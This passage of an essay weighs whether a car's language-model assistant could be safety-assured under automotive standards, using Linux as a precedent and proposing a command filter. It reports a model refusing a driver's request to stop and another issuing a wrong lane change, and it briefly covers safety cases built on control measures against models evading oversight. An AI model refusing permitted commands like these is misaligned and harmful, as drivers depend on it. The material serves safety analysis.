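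Some of the models' commands were also wrong. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another run, speech recognition returned empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 issued a command to change lanes to the left. The models agreed with a simple keyword program on 57 to 70 percent of the driver's commands. This agreement rate is a poor measure of their accuracy, because the keyword program itself responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change. Feakins and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such failures occur and do not estimate how often.

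#### Starting from the hazard

As with Linux, the analysis should start with the car. One hazard is that the assistant shortens the following distance too much. At 120 kilometres per hour, cutting the gap from two seconds to half a second reduces it from 67 metres to 17. A team might rate the severity S3, the exposure E4 and the controllability C2, because a driver who notices the change can brake. These ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C, and nobody could develop a language model to that level today.

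The carmaker can put a command filter, a small conventional program, between the model and the cruise control. The filter accepts only a few settings and rejects any gap below 1.2 seconds, or 40 metres at this speed. If drivers can already choose that gap with a button, the worst command that can pass the filter is one the carmaker already considers acceptable. The ASIL C requirement then applies to the filter, which is short enough to specify and test completely. The model can remain QM, provided it cannot interfere with the filter, for example because it runs on another computer.

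The filter can't detect a setting that is within the limits but isn't what the driver wanted, such as a shorter gap when the driver asked for a longer one. The car could display the new gap and wait for the driver to confirm it. The filter also can't replace a missing command, so a driver must never depend on the assistant to stop the car.

#### Writing the assumptions of use

A supplier normally writes down the assumptions of use for its component. AI companies publish usage policies, but these mainly list prohibited uses, so the carmaker would have to draft most of the assumptions itself.

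| Assumption of use | Does it work? |
|---|---|
| The model can affect driving only through listed settings, and the filter checks every command | Yes. Engineers can inspect and test the interface |
| The car remains safe if an answer is late or missing | Yes. The old setting stays active, and the driver has the pedals and buttons |
| The carmaker uses only the version it has tested | Yes for a model stored in the car; on a provider's server, only if the contract guarantees it |
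| Every command comes from the driver's own request | In part. A button on the steering wheel helps, but the microphone also picks up passengers and the radio |
| The model follows the system prompt | No. Tests can show only that it usually does |
| Abilities that the car does not need remain inactive | No. Nobody can list them all or remove them |

The assumptions that work are about the car around the model, while the two that fail completely are about the model's own behaviour. For Linux, an integrator can also write some assumptions about the operating system's own behaviour, such as a list of permitted system calls, and have a tool enforce them.

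#### Choosing the provenance and complexity classes

ISO/PAS 8926 classifies existing software by its development process (P1 to P3) and its complexity (C1 to C3). ISO wrote it for conventional software, and it would not apply to a model that has no safety requirements. Trying the method on the assistant is still instructive.

P1 requires evidence that the development process follows an appropriate standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as informed by standards including ISO 42001. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and an approach informed by it need not follow it. P2 requires the carmaker to know the gaps in the process and judge them acceptable. With Linux, the carmaker can study the public patch history and re-examine patches that had little review. It has no such history for a closed model, and even developers who publish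 a model's weights often withhold the training data.

A list of the model's ingredients would help, but Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that there is no widely adopted standard for one, and that most users could not check whether the list matched the product they received. Without special access to the developer's records, the carmaker should choose P3.

The model is clearly very complex. With the command filter, the carmaker can argue that this complexity creates little risk in this design and choose C2. P3 and C2 give Class II, which allows use with further analysis and verification. Without the filter, the rating would be P3 and C3, which means "not recommended".

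For Class II, the carmaker can describe the interfaces, measure response times and test the assistant in the car. The required work fails when the engineers have to identify the model's internal parts and their failure modes. ELISA found this step slow for Linux, but the kernel has parts with distinct tasks, such as the scheduler and the memory manager. A layer of a neural network is easy to name, but it has no separate task for which anyone could write a requirement.

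#### How many commands to test

McDermid and colleagues give one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours as a typical target in safety engineering. The carmaker would need about 3 million commands without an unsafe response to claim this rate for the assistant with 95 percent confidence. At 3.1 seconds per command, one test computer would take about 107 days to run them, and a hundred computers would take about one day. A carmaker could therefore repeat the test for each new model.

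The result would apply only to the kinds of requests in the test, and drivers have accents, interrupt themselves and use expressions nobody thought to include. A person or a program would also have to judge 3 million responses. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, quotes a colleague who points out that Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that statistical evaluation cannot establish in advance that a function meets SIL 2 or higher. With the filter, the carmaker doesn't need to prove such a rate for the model.

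### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024, eleven months after ISO/PAS 8926. It adapts two existing standards to AI, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are unsafe even when nothing malfunctions. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project must build its own assurance argument.

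The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still do the hazard analysis. For the AI system, the specification covers safety requirements, data sets, tests, safety analysis, monitoring on the road and renewed approval after retraining. One annex contains an example of STPA, the method ELISA used for the warning lamp.

This framework suits a carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector. The carmaker can decide that the data must include people in dark clothes at night, collect those pictures and test the result. A carmaker that buys a language model has no control over the training data. If the model runs on a provider's server, the specification doesn't cover its development, although it does cover the model's effects on the car (ISO, 2024).

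Feakins and colleagues also criticise the specification for covering value alignment too briefly. It defines value alignment as behaviour in line with human values and the expected intent of the system. The methods it suggests include adversarial testing and an explicit specification of values, which a carmaker would probably write into the system prompt. The refusal to stop shows why the definition is hard to apply, since a developer may intend a chatbot to refuse some requests, but refusing is dangerous in a car.

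*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, which is not the case for Level 3 driving. The command filter avoids this problem for following distance because the requirement is a simple limit. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, but its catalogue lists both preliminary revision projects as abandoned.

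### What a model's provider owes the carmaker

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act entitles a carmaker that builds on a general-purpose model to documentation from the model's provider, whereas the Linux community gives carmakers no such entitlement. The documentation must be enough for the carmaker to understand the model's abilities and limits, and must include the permitted uses, the format of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. The provider may protect its trade secrets, so the carmaker can't count on seeing the data itself or the internal test results.

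Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A carmaker that uses an open-source model, which it can store, freeze and examine, may therefore have a weaker right to documentation than one that rents a closed model.

In its guide to the Act, Standard Intelligence emphasises that the company offering the finished system remains responsible for all of it, including the model, despite the provider's duty. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement with suppliers on information and technical access, similar to the development interface agreement in ISO 26262. Models have an advantage over Linux here, because a model has an owner who can sign such an agreement, while nobody can sign one for Linux. The Act leaves most of its high-risk rules for cars to vehicle approval law, so a carmaker should put the terms on information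 and technical access in its own contract.

The stricter duties for the most advanced models concern systemic risks, which the European Commission (2025) says the safety chapter of its code of practice is meant to manage. A provider could follow every practice in that chapter without testing whether its model confuses a longer following distance with a shorter one.

### Safety cases for the most advanced models

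AI developers have also adopted the safety case. In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed it for the most advanced models, citing its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Clymer et al. described four possible arguments: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures prevent one, the model behaves as intended, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety policies.

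Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that proposals for AI safety cases adopted the name but left out much of the method. Safety engineers work on a safety case from the design stage until the product goes out of use. The proposals for AI mostly rely on an argument, made at release, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues argue that engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

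This criticism is almost the reverse of the usual one about Linux. Traditional assurance relied heavily on the development process, and people who wanted to use Linux had to argue for more evidence about the product. AI developers already rely mainly on tests of the product, and their critics want more evidence about how they built it. AI developers therefore learn little from the conclusion that process evidence is not enough, although it is correct for AI models.

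OpenAI now applies the risk assessment process in its governance framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model could get around oversight. This partly addresses the objection that the argument covers only release, but an assessment of a finished model still begins after its developer has chosen the training data.

A carmaker can use little of an AI developer's safety case directly. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, whereas a badly chosen following distance might kill one family. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a broader framework for both specialised and general-purpose AI. McDermid and colleagues sketch how the developer's argument about the model could form one module in a safety case for the whole product. To be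 useful, that module would have to describe what the model can do and also how it fails, just as a component supplier describes how its part can fail.

### Is Linux a usable precedent?

The best argument for following the Linux precedent is that it does not require understanding the AI model. Elektrobit made no safety claim about the Linux kernel and put the protection outside it, and the command filter applies the same approach to the assistant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that trust in AI models in physical systems should come from independently checkable evidence and from limits on what the model's outputs can do, and that nobody needs to verify the whole model first.

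*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues instead that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. It cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic. This objection holds for a model that has to meet a safety requirement alone, because the model's error rate depends on what people say to it and can change whenever they start saying something new. The objection goes too far if it rules out every use of a model, since ISO 26262 already accepts failure rates for hardware, and a system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable.

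The more serious objection is that a general-purpose model's hazards, unlike a car's, are not bounded. A car can hurt people in many ways, but the assistant can change its driving only through the listed settings, which engineers can go through one by one. AI developers also worry that a general-purpose model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and political manipulation. The possible harm depends on what users ask for and which tools the model can reach. Feakins and colleagues note that it is still unclear which hazards a safety case for such a model should include.

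The protections also differ. A filter for the following distance compares two numbers, whereas a filter that detects instructions for a weapon has to interpret language, so its developers will probably build it from another AI model with weaknesses of its own. Linux is therefore a good precedent for a model whose outputs a simple program can check, but a poor one for a chatbot or an AI agent with open internet access.

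Both situations can occur in the same car. Suppose the brake warning lamp lights up correctly and the driver asks the assistant what it means. If the assistant answers that the lamp is nothing to worry about, the driver may keep driving with failing brakes. The command filter cannot prevent this, because the answer changes no setting. The carmaker could prepare a fixed answer for every warning lamp, but it cannot foresee every question to which a wrong answer would be dangerous.
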